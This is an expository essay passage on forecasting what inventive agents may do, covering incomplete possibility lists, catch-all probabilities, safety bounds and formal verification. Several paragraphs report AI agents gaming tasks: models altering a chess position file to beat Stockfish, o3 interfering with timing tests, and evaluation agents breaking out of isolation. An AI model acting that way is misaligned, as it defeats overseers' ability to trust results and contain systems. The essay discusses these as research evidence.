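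Lange thinks that "unless something interferes" has a definite meaning for people who share enough background knowledge. Any physicist, for example, knows not to apply the law of thermal expansion to a bar that is being hammered. Earman and Roberts object that the experts could then change what counts as interference whenever a prediction failed. Forecasting an inventor adds another difficulty, because the experts built their shared understanding from past cases and the inventor may produce a case unlike any of them.

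Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to give programs common sense. McCarthy called it the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). A program that plans to cross a river by rowing boat needs to know when a boat is usable. The oars and the rowlocks that hold them must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Somebody can always add another condition to the list.

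McCarthy illustrated this with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A state can be described by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, which gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. The standard solution goes from 331 to 000 in eleven crossings. McCarthy then imagines somebody who suggests crossing by a bridge half a mile upstream, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. After the puzzler excludes bridges, this "inventive dunce" proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. On hearing the standard solution, he objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it.

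McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a rule that lets a program assume that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If somebody later mentions a leak in the boat, the program withdraws its conclusion. McCarthy accepted that this is safe only in puzzles, where everyone agrees that nothing relevant has been left out. At a real river, the conclusion is a conjecture. It is less reliable when one of the travelers is an inventor, who could build a bridge after the program has correctly concluded that there is none.

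### The case for listing

On one view, the conditions an inventor may create can be listed in advance, because every invention is an arrangement of atoms. If a riverbank is described by the positions and speeds of its particles, the space of possible states includes a bridge before anybody thinks of building one. It also includes the swim bladder, the wheel and Haber's ammonia plant. An inventor can bring the world into a state it has never been in before, but that state was already in the space. "Function" and "use" are convenient words for groups of these states, and a complete list doesn't need them.

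Longo and colleagues reply that most of these states will never occur. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are about 10^260 possible proteins with 200 links. If each of the 10^80 particles in the universe had made a new one in every smallest meaningful unit of time since the universe began, about 10^141 would exist by now. At that rate, making all of them would take some 10^119 times the age of the universe. (Longo and colleagues give a factor of 10^39, which is still far too long.) Which proteins exist therefore depends on history. This makes them hard to predict, but the possible proteins can still be listed in advance, because the phrase "every chain of 200 amino acids" covers them all.

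They also argue that a function is not a physical property of a part. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and a description of its atoms would cover both effects without marking the pumping as the one that keeps the animal alive. This is a better objection, but in making it they accept that the list is complete and complain only that it leaves out what a biologist wants to know.

The list also has to be based on correct physics. In 1890, even a careful physicist listing everything that could darken a photographic plate would have left out the radiation from uranium. Earman and Roberts allow for this, since they claim only that a fundamental theory needs no added exceptions if it is true.

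### Four lists for one chip

An electronic circuit from the 1990s shows what each kind of list is good for. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes how he used a program that imitated evolution instead of designing the circuit himself. The program tested every candidate on a real, reconfigurable chip, kept the circuits that came closest to separating the tones, and varied them to produce the next generation.

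After thousands of generations, the search found a circuit that performed the task. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), it had no clock, which an engineer would normally use to time the tones, and used no components outside the chip. It occupied a square of 100 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, so an engineer would expect them to do nothing, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. They presumably affected neighboring cells in some other way, perhaps through the power supply.

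The search controlled 1,800 on-off settings, so there were 2^1800, or about 10^542, possible circuits. Before the experiment, an engineer could have tried at least four ways to list what it might produce.

| What the list contains | Number of entries | Does it cover the evolved circuit? | What an engineer can learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States of every particle in the chip | Far too many to write down | Yes | Nothing, without a vast calculation for each entry |
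| Combinations of the 1,800 settings | About 10^542 | Yes | What the search can try, but not what it will do |
| Working designs made of gates and wires | Few enough to study | No | How each design works |
| "Tells the tones apart" and "does not" | 2 | Yes | Nothing about how |

The list of particle states is complete, but it doesn't show which states matter. The engineer has to define success, for example as an output that is high for one tone and low for the other, and work out which states meet that definition. With unlimited computing power she could do this, because she knows what she wants. But she could not use the list to find an effect she had never thought of. If the circuit also gave off a faint radio signal that disturbed hearing aids in the next room, the signal would follow from the particle states, but she would notice it only if she thought to check hearing aids.

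The list of designs is short and very informative, but it omits any design that relies on an effect the engineer's concepts don't cover. In terms of gates and wires, an unconnected cell does nothing, so no working design on the list depends on one. After this experiment, a sensible engineer would add that cells may influence each other through the power supply. But she would be adding it after the discovery, and the next search might produce a design that exploits some other effect.

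The two-entry list is short and complete, which shows that a list's vocabulary matters more than its length. It works like dividing every future of a valley into those in which the village stays dry and those in which it floods. No inventor can produce a state outside both groups. However, the list doesn't describe how the village might flood, and somebody had to think of flooding before writing the list.

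Engineers have the list of settings more often than any other list, because it covers what a system can do. Thompson's search could only choose from 10^542 possible circuits. But the same settings worked less well when he loaded them into a different part of the same chip, since no two patches of silicon are quite alike. Engineers can therefore have a complete list of an agent's actions without being able to list the conditions those actions will create.

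Accidents can also add to what a device can do. *Emergence of Organisms* describes hypothetical robots that sweep a floor where bumps happen to lie near the charging sockets. One robot hits something hard, which dents its aluminum body exactly where the bumps fit, so it now reaches the sockets faster. A designer's list of parts would include the brushes, the battery and the sensors, but probably not a dent that works as a sensor.

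### A definition of open-endedness

AI researchers have tried to define what it means for a system to keep producing new things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as designs or strategies. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts artifact number T, which is still to come. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

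- **Novelty:** for every t and every T after t, some later artifact T′ is harder to predict, so that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** seeing more of the series makes any given later artifact easier to predict, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

E stands for the expected value. A television that shows random static fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns how the static is distributed and then has nothing more to learn. If somebody keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of static, it fails the learnability condition, because the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next.

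Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but could learn nothing from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft could understand them but might find nothing new. The system would be open-ended only for a student of aerospace engineering.

Their main real example is AlphaGo, considered as the series of increasingly strong players produced during training. People who study its games do better against it, but later versions still beat them. Another example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. It was open-ended for only about a month of training, after which its new abilities began to level off.

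This definition doesn't imply that nobody can list the artifacts. Suppose a walker tosses a coin before each step and goes one step left or right. The best forecast of the walker's position after T steps is the position after t steps, and the expected squared error is

E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t.

The observer's error grows as they look further ahead and shrinks as they see more steps, so the walk meets both conditions. But every position is a whole number, and we could have listed them all before the first toss. The positions in AlphaGo's games could also be listed in advance, because each is an arrangement of stones on the board. Hughes and colleagues could answer that the observer chooses what to measure, and that few people would choose to measure the walk's position. The definition then relies on somebody's judgment of what is interesting, which the list of particle states lacked.

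The learnability condition, however, helps describe strong uncontainability. Hughes and colleagues point out that if a system's products became too complex for people to learn from, the system would no longer be open-ended for human observers, however inventive it was. People also could not give it informed direction. The mouse among the aircraft designs is in this position, as were the people with the sketch of the air conditioner.

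### Cases from circuits, games and language models

Thompson's search exploited the silicon in his circuit, but Bird and Layzell's 2002 search produced an oscillator that picked up signals from computers elsewhere in the room. The experimenters had not thought of those computers as part of the experiment, and even a list of every particle on the circuit board would have left them out. A complete list has to cover everything that can affect the device.

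In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. They rewarded the hiders when no seeker could see them and the seekers when one could. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself even when it wasn't on the ground.

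The researchers had the simulator's entire program but hadn't known that it allowed agents to ride on boxes. Every state the agents could reach followed from rules already written down. In that sense the researchers had a complete, detailed list of possible states, but the coarser list of strategies they had in mind didn't include riding on a box.

Language models have found unintended solutions in much more ordinary settings. In 2025 the research group Palisade told several models to beat Stockfish at chess and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to win by altering the file that stored the position. The same year, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make programs run faster, sometimes interfered with how the test measured time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity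 evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Most of these cases involve conditions that somebody could have listed. Any programmer can understand the idea of editing a file that stores a chess position, and electrical engineers knew long before 2002 that a strip of metal can act as an antenna. The designers left these things out because they didn't think of them or didn't think they would matter. These omissions are evidence for the weaker form of cognitive uncontainability. Thompson's circuit comes closest to the strong form, because an engineer who saw its wiring diagram beforehand would have had good reason to think that some essential cells did nothing.

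The cases are weak evidence of how often this happens. People write about a search that turns a circuit board into a radio, but not about the many that produce a textbook circuit, so a collection of anecdotes makes unlisted solutions look more common than they are. It can also make them look less common, because it leaves out cases where a program gets a high score by an unintended route and nobody checks how.

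Researchers can correct the first error by inspecting runs at random instead of waiting for odd ones. If they examined 200 of 10,000 runs and found unintended solutions in four, they could estimate a rate of about 2% for that task. The second error is harder to remove because the inspectors would count only the solutions they recognized as unintended.

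## Assigning probability to possibilities nobody has described

A forecaster who knows that a list of possibilities is incomplete can add a line for "something else" and give it a probability. Philosophers call this line the catch-all hypothesis, a name that goes back to Abner Shimony's work in 1970. Without it, the probabilities should sum to one only if the list is complete. The statistician George Barnard had already raised the problem of incomplete lists in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *The "catch-all" factor* (Barnard, 2015). He thought it "just not true" that anyone can list every hypothesis that might explain some data.

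### What the evidence says about "something else"

To apply Bayes' rule to a hypothesis, we need its prior probability and the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The second is harder to find for the catch-all hypothesis. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates this with a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests them for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive.

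A careful kitchen would produce this result once in ten billion times (0.01^5), and a careless one about once in 3,000 (0.2^5, or 0.032%). If the inspector began with even odds, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be faulty and turn positive no matter what they touch.

Suppose she had allowed for surprises from the start, with 1% on "something else" and the rest split evenly between the two kinds of kitchen. Let q be the chance of five positive tests if something else is going on. After the tests, the probability of "something else" is

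0.01q / (0.01q + 0.495 × 0.00032),

leaving out the careful kitchen, whose contribution is negligible. The answer depends almost entirely on q.

| Chance of five positives if "something else" is true (q) | Probability of "something else" after the tests |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 98% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.032%, the same as for a careless kitchen | 2% |
| 0% | 0% |

Faulty strips would make q 100%, but she hasn't thought of them yet. Shimony advised against giving the catch-all any number. Wenmackers and Romeijn represent it by a set of probability assignments, which here leaves her with every answer from 0% to 98%. She can still say that a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one, because q doesn't affect that ratio. But if she may close the restaurant only when she is 90% sure that the kitchen is careless, she can't decide from the ratio alone.

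De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that people can know a good deal about a possibility they can't describe. Someone who gets a wrapped book from a friend who loves experimental literature may reasonably expect it to be neither a novel nor a poetry collection, without knowing what else it could be. De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. This seems right, and the inspector might be in the same position. If her office's files show that five positives out of five have nearly always had some unexpected cause, she can estimate q without guessing the cause. But she needs a record of similar cases, and a forecaster facing a new kind of inventor may not have one.

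The catch-all also has to supply the probability for every theory proposed later. The philosopher John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from it, and worried that later ones would get less and less probability. If the catch-all starts at 10% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first gets 5% and the tenth about 0.01%, even though the tenth may be no less plausible than the first.

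### Keeping the old ratios

Economists and philosophers call it awareness growth when someone comes to consider a possibility they had not represented at all. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for revising probabilities when this happens. In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence rules out some possibilities, and the probabilities of those that remain grow in proportion. Under reverse Bayesianism a new possibility arrives, and the old ones shrink in proportion. For any two old possibilities A and B that exclude each other,

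P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B),

where P₊ is the probability after the discovery.

An observer of Palisade's experiment, in which language models had to beat the chess engine Stockfish, might give a model a 90% chance of losing and a 10% chance of drawing, then realize that the model could alter the file that stores the position. If this new possibility gets 20%, the others fall to 72% and 8%, which keeps their ratio at nine to one.

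Karni and Vierø build their state space from acts and consequences, with each state specifying what every act would lead to. Two acts with two possible consequences give four states, and discovering a third consequence raises this to nine. People can also discover a new act, or a link between an act and a consequence they already knew. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They knew about yellow fever, but not that the water bred the mosquitoes that carried it.

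The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and the observer's 20% didn't come from the theory. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that if the results of different acts are independent, the old probabilities and the chances of the newly discovered results together determine all the other probabilities, but someone still has to supply the chances of the new results.

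In some cases, the old ratios should also change. In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) describes a person who is about to see a fair coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. The person then learns that some coins of this type show Stonehenge instead.

| Result | Before | After, with the old ratio kept | After, with the coin still fair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
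| Heads | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Tails, showing a lion | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Tails, showing Stonehenge | Not considered | 10% | 10% |

The last column is clearly better. The middle column follows the rule and makes tails more likely than heads, even though the person has learned nothing to suggest that the coin is unfair.

Mahtani pairs this with a case that has the same structure. You are staying in a flat with Bob, a tenant, and his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You give each man 50%, then realize that there may be a second tenant. You would naturally take some probability from both men, as the rule requires. The two cases differ in what people know about coins and flats, and no rule that uses only the old probabilities and the structure of the new list can account for that difference.

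Steele and Stefánsson conclude in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that no general rule governs these revisions. In one of their examples, first hearing of special relativity changed how physicists compared hypotheses they were already considering, such as whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. The ratio between two old hypotheses' probabilities should stay the same only when the new idea favors neither over the other, and an interesting discovery often favors one.

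### Planning for a surprise

People often know they are likely to become aware of something new, even though they can't know what it will be. Steele and Stefánsson discuss proposals to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried this on the scale needed, and a sensible policymaker would expect side effects that aren't on any current list.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be. They accept a more modest one that stands for whatever the policymaker suspects is missing. Suppose that across the listed outcomes the project is worth 10 units more than doing nothing, and the policymaker gives "something else" a probability of 20%. The project breaks even if the unlisted outcomes are worth −40 on average, because

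0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0.

The policymaker now has to answer the narrower question of whether the unforeseen effects of comparable technologies have been that bad on average. Karni and Vierø (2016) likewise extended their theory to people who expect discoveries and so have beliefs about how likely they are to meet an unknown consequence.

Steele and Stefánsson also defend a principle they call Awareness Reflection. If you expect to become aware of more possibilities and nothing else about you will change, your probability for a statement today should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later. If you think your probability for "something else" is equally likely to become 10% or 30%, it should be 20% now. If you break this rule, you could lose money to a bookmaker who sells you a bet today and buys it back for less after your awareness has grown.

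This keeps present and future opinions consistent, but a forecaster could satisfy it while assigning almost any probability to the catch-all. The forecaster needs evidence about how often new things turn up to choose a specific value.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

One way to get that evidence comes from Alan Turing's codebreaking work during the Second World War, which his colleague I. J. Good developed and published in 1953. Suppose a safety office has a file of 1,000 incidents, sorted into kinds, and 30 of them are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is

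30 / 1,000 = 3%.

The reason is that 30 of the 1,000 incidents are the only one of their kind, so each would have surprised someone who had seen the other 999. The remaining 970 would not have, because each has at least one other of its kind in the file. If the next incident comes from the same source, it should have about the same 3% chance of surprising the office.

Each incident has a 3% chance of being of a new kind, so the chance that at least one of the next hundred will be is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. The office can calculate this without describing any unseen kind, which answers the complaint that nobody can put a number on the catch-all.

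The estimate depends on how the office sorts incidents into kinds. It is 100% if every incident counts as its own kind, and zero if they are all filed under "accident". The method also doesn't estimate how serious a new kind of incident would be.

It also assumes that the source of the incidents stays the same. Suppose the office fixes the cause of every kind of incident in the file. If the incidents come from wear and tear, about 3% of the old number should remain, all of new kinds. If they come from a burglar, closing the known ways in gives the burglar a reason to look for others, and there may soon be as many break-ins as before. The file only records what the burglar did while the known ways in were still open.

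An agent that learns can mislead the office even when nobody fixes anything. The seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment started riding on boxes only after long training. Someone who had sorted a thousand games from just before then by kind of play might well have found no kind that occurred only once, and so put the chance of a new kind at about zero. An agent can also choose when to do something new. For example, a burglar might save the best method for the most valuable house, and until then the file would contain no record of it.

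### Theories that past scientists missed

In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford used the history of science to argue that the catch-all deserves a large share of the probability. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is one of those they considered. Stanford argued that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence then available supported those theories equally well. Darwin, for example, thought that parts of a parent's body gave off particles that collected in the reproductive cells. He didn't seriously consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both had grown from the same inherited material. Stanford concluded that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

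Suppose three theories each have a probability of 20% and the catch-all has 40%. An experiment rules out two of the theories, and its result is equally probable under the third theory and the catch-all. The third theory's probability rises only to 33%, though a scientist who had left out the catch-all would consider the theory proved.

The philosopher Michael Devitt replied that scientific methods have improved, so the failures of the nineteenth century are a poor guide to the present. Stanford answered that peer review and large grants may have made scientists less adventurous. Neither argument gives a rate. They disagree about whether the source has stayed the same, which is also a questionable assumption of the Good–Turing estimate. The proof about matrix multiplication suggests that, at least in mathematics, experts can still miss important ideas in a field they have worked on for decades.

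A forecast can be accurate even when the forecaster's list of theories is incomplete. Nobody in 1850 had conceived of general relativity, but astronomers predicted eclipses very well with Newton's theory, because the two theories give nearly the same positions for the moon. A forecast becomes unreliable when a missing theory would give a different prediction for the event than the listed theories do.

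### A bound on harm, if the truth is in the set

An AI system could consider many world models and refuse any action that is dangerous according to any plausible one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out what such a system could guarantee. Suppose one of the models, which the paper calls theories, is correct, but nobody knows which. If the system always uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory, the true probability of harm can't exceed that estimate. But a large set of theories will usually include one that rates every action as dangerous, so Bengio and colleagues exclude theories that the data have made implausible.

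They rank the theories by their probability given the data. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The table applies this rule to four invented theories about one action.

| Theory | Probability after the data | Share of the total down to this line | Chance of harm according to the theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
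| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 0.5% |
| C | 9% | 9.1% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 90% |

If α is 5%, theory D is excluded and the highest remaining estimate is 20%. The average of all four theories' estimates, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is only 2.9%. A system that refuses any action with an estimate above 5% would therefore refuse this one if it used the 20% bound, but allow it if it used the average.

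The bound holds under one condition. Let δ be the risk of failure that the designers accept. If

α < δ × (the true theory's probability before any data),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories that stay in, however long the system runs. The proof relies on the fact that the true theory is unlikely to look very bad, because it generated the data. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ.

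A stronger guarantee makes the system more cautious. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, the condition is met only if the true theory started with a probability above 50%. If its starting probability may have been as low as 10%, α has to be below 1%. Theory D then stays under consideration, and the bound rises to 90%.

Bengio and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a simulated gambling game with ten options, where the game "explodes" if a payout is too high. The safeguard blocked almost every action when α was close to zero and allowed frequent explosions when α was close to one. At values in between, it did about as well as simple averaging. The true payout rule was always one of up to 1,024 that the system considered, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the true rule is not among those considered.

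In another of their examples, a forecaster considers only two theories of a coin, that it lands heads 75% of the time or 25% of the time, and starts with even odds. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds for the first theory by three and each tail divides them by three, so once there have been five more heads than tails, the odds are 243 to one in favor of the first theory. With α at 1%, the second theory drops out. If tails would cause harm, the forecaster now puts the chance of harm at no more than 25%, when it is really 50%.

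More tosses don't help, because with a fair coin heads and tails keep trading the lead, by ever larger margins. The forecaster will therefore keep swinging from near certainty in one wrong theory to near certainty in the other. Adding "something else" to the set of theories doesn't solve this either, because a theory can gain or lose probability only if it specifies how likely each toss result is.

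### Putting every program in the set

A forecaster could avoid leaving out the truth by including every computer program that makes predictions, much as the earlier printout included every text up to 500 characters. Each program would get a starting probability that halves with every extra bit of length. If some program describes the world correctly, it is in the set, even if nobody has thought of it.

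In theory, such a forecaster would do very well. Its probability for any series of events is at least the true program's probability for the series multiplied by that program's starting weight. Suppose the true program is 1,000 bits long, with a weight of 2^−1000, and predicts every event with certainty. The forecaster can then give the actual event a probability of 50% or less no more than 1,000 times, because each time at least halves its probability for the whole series, which can't fall below 2^−1000. This limit holds even if the source learns and changes, the case in which the Good–Turing estimate failed, provided that the program describes how the source does so.

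But we can't tell from the calculation when the surprises will come, and one of them may be the harmful event. A starting weight of 2^−1000 would also force α in Bengio and colleagues' bound below about 10^−301. The set would then include a great many programs that agree with all the data so far and predict disaster next. Bengio and colleagues list such excessive caution among the problems they haven't solved. Finally, no computer can carry out the full calculation, because that would require solving the halting problem.

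### Agents that predict each other

That last point matters most when the world contains another agent that is doing the same thing. If a forecaster's list contains only computable programs, and the other agent uses a method that no program can carry out, the list again omits the true method. Game theorists encountered this problem in a simpler form. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game will learn to predict one another if each starts by assigning some positive probability to what the others are actually doing, a condition called having a grain of truth.

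It is surprisingly hard to ensure that each player's list of possibilities includes what the other will actually do. Suppose Ann and Bob repeatedly choose heads or tails. Ann wins when their choices match, and Bob wins when they differ. Ann considers two possibilities, that Bob always plays heads or that he always plays tails. Her best plan is to see what he plays first and then copy it. Bob considers the same two possibilities about Ann, so his list doesn't include copying. If he adds it, his best plan is to find out whether she is copying and exploit it if she is, but that plan isn't on Ann's list. Each time one player's list grows, that player's best plan may change to one that isn't on the other's list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this circularity as the core of the problem.

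The players need a set of strategies that also contains the best plans of players who reason about that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a large set of this kind, containing every strategy a computer could follow and the best plans for a wide range of starting beliefs about the set itself. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains in more detail, the agents use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle avoids the trap that caught the computer that had to announce which lamp would light, because the oracle may answer at random. If a program does the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts, the oracle can give each of the two possible answers half the time. The program then takes each action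 half the time, which matches the oracle's fifty-fifty prediction.

An agent that predicts well may still act badly. Leike and colleagues found that agents who always take the action that looks best may never learn to act optimally in an unknown environment, because they may never try the actions they would need to learn from. Agents do better if they pick a theory at random, in proportion to its probability, and act on it for a while. When such agents interact in any unknown environment that a computer could simulate, they come close to an equilibrium, in which none of them could gain much by changing only its own strategy.

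*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) builds sets of this kind for any number of players, whether or not they know the rules of the game. "Limit-computable" means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can generally tell when it has settled. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* looks for a set broad enough to include agents that are part of the world they predict.

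In these solutions all the agents reason with equally powerful tools, but a person trying to predict a more capable agent has weaker ones. Even if the agent's exact program is on the person's list, they have to work out what the program would do before they can compare it with the evidence, and as with Deep Blue's moves, that may take far too long.

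## Safety guarantees that cover actions nobody has predicted

A proof can sometimes show that none of the actions open to an agent would cause a particular harm, even when nobody can predict which one it will take. This is the strongest reply to the arguments about unpredictability, and it accepts their conclusions. The difficulty is making sure the proof covers everything the agent could do and everything that could follow.

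### One proof for a year of decisions

Suppose an AI system runs the gates of a reservoir above a village, and the village stays dry as long as the water behind the dam is no more than 10 meters deep. Rain and streams raise the level by at most 3 meters a day, and the gates can lower it by up to 5. The engineers don't trust the system, so they add an interlock, a simple mechanism that can override it. When the water is more than 7 meters deep, at a depth of w meters, the interlock makes the gates lower it by at least w − 7 meters that day. Otherwise, the system can choose any setting.

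Let S be the set of safe levels, A(w) the releases that the interlock permits at level w, and R the possible daily inflows. The engineers need to prove that

∀w ∈ S, ∀a ∈ A(w), ∀r ∈ R: w + r − a ∈ S,

where ∀ means "for every". Above 7 meters, the worst case is the largest inflow with the smallest permitted release, which gives w + 3 − (w − 7) = 10. At 7 meters or below, the level can't rise past 10 even if the gates stay shut. So the next day is always safe if today is, and a reservoir that starts at a safe level will stay at one.

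If the system chooses among 50 gate settings each day, it has about 10^620 possible plans for a year. The proof covers all of them, including irrigation schemes no engineer would have thought of. It also covers any weather within the stated limit, so nobody has to forecast the rain. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent such a proof, because the engineers could choose an interlock simple enough to verify. The proofs about successors that Soares and Fallenstein discuss have the same form.

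### Every file under 64 megabytes

Attackers often break into computers by sending a program a file that its programmers didn't expect. For example, an image file might give a false size for the picture, causing the program to write data outside the memory it has reserved. Nobody can predict what file an inventive attacker will send. Programmers usually search for dangerous files by fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. But the number of possible files under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them.

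Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that cover attacks nobody has predicted. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern 239 small test programs that pass data to these libraries. They show that each program will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. An attacker may invent a new kind of input, but it will still be a string of bytes, and the proofs cover every string under that size.

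According to OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into formal statements. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody has to read them, because a proof-checking program called Rocq verifies each step. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs, in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overrun the memory reserved for them.

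In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) says that testing produces "exists" claims and formal verification produces "forall" claims. If a tester finds a file that crashes a program, anyone can confirm it by opening the file. A claim about every file is much more useful but harder for a person to check, because a mistake in the definitions could make it worthless. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

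A second result from the same month shows why it matters exactly which property is proved. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a program for x86 processors, the kind in most personal computers. The proof covers every run from start to finish and guarantees that any run that reaches the programmer's own code ends in the specified way. But it allows the program to crash earlier, in the standard start-up code.

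Leip also notes that the proof assumes a specific processor model, an operating system that does not refuse certain requests for memory, and no outside interference with the program. The last assumption is a shielding condition in Cartwright's sense. Anthropic's proofs have similar limits. They apply to RISC-V processors, although Anthropic acknowledges, in a sentence Leip quotes, that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". OpenNET adds that the proofs don't model programs that do several things at once, code loaded from shared libraries while a program runs, or faulty hardware.

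Hardware that departs from its mathematical model is a practical problem. In the usual model of a computer, a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. On some real memory chips, a program that rapidly and repeatedly reads one row of cells can flip bits in neighboring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs about those systems contained no logical error, but they didn't cover states in which a cell had changed without being written to.

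### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want comparable guarantees for AI systems that act in the physical world. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification defines which results are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The table shows what each component would be in three cases.

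| Component | The reservoir | Anthropic's software proofs | A chatbot that must never give harmful advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | Water level, inflow and release | A RISC-V processor running Linux | What people do with the advice, and what happens to them |
| Safety specification | The water is at most 10 meters deep | The program exits without crashing | A formal definition of harm |
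| Verifier | A line of algebra | Rocq | Unknown |

The AI system can remain a black box. Suppose it proposes a plan for the reservoir, and the operators carry out only plans that pass the verifier. The guarantee then depends on the verifier and the world model, not on how or why the system came up with the plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely. The harvest agent that ruined the village's river could always get a slightly higher score by harming the river a little more. An agent that only has to keep the water below 10 meters gains nothing by doing more than that. This removes the incentive to keep pushing for a higher score, but the specification still has to describe the right thing. A measurable stand-in for harm may match real harm well in ordinary situations but fail when a capable agent plans around it.

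Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of confidence. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, we can estimate its failure rate, but only for similar conditions. Those conditions may change if other drivers learn that the car always gives way and start driving more aggressively around it. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers brought the rate below 0.4% per decade once they had a better theory. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because nobody was searching for a load that the bridge engineers had left out of their calculations, while an inventive agent might search for a similar gap in its safety guarantee.

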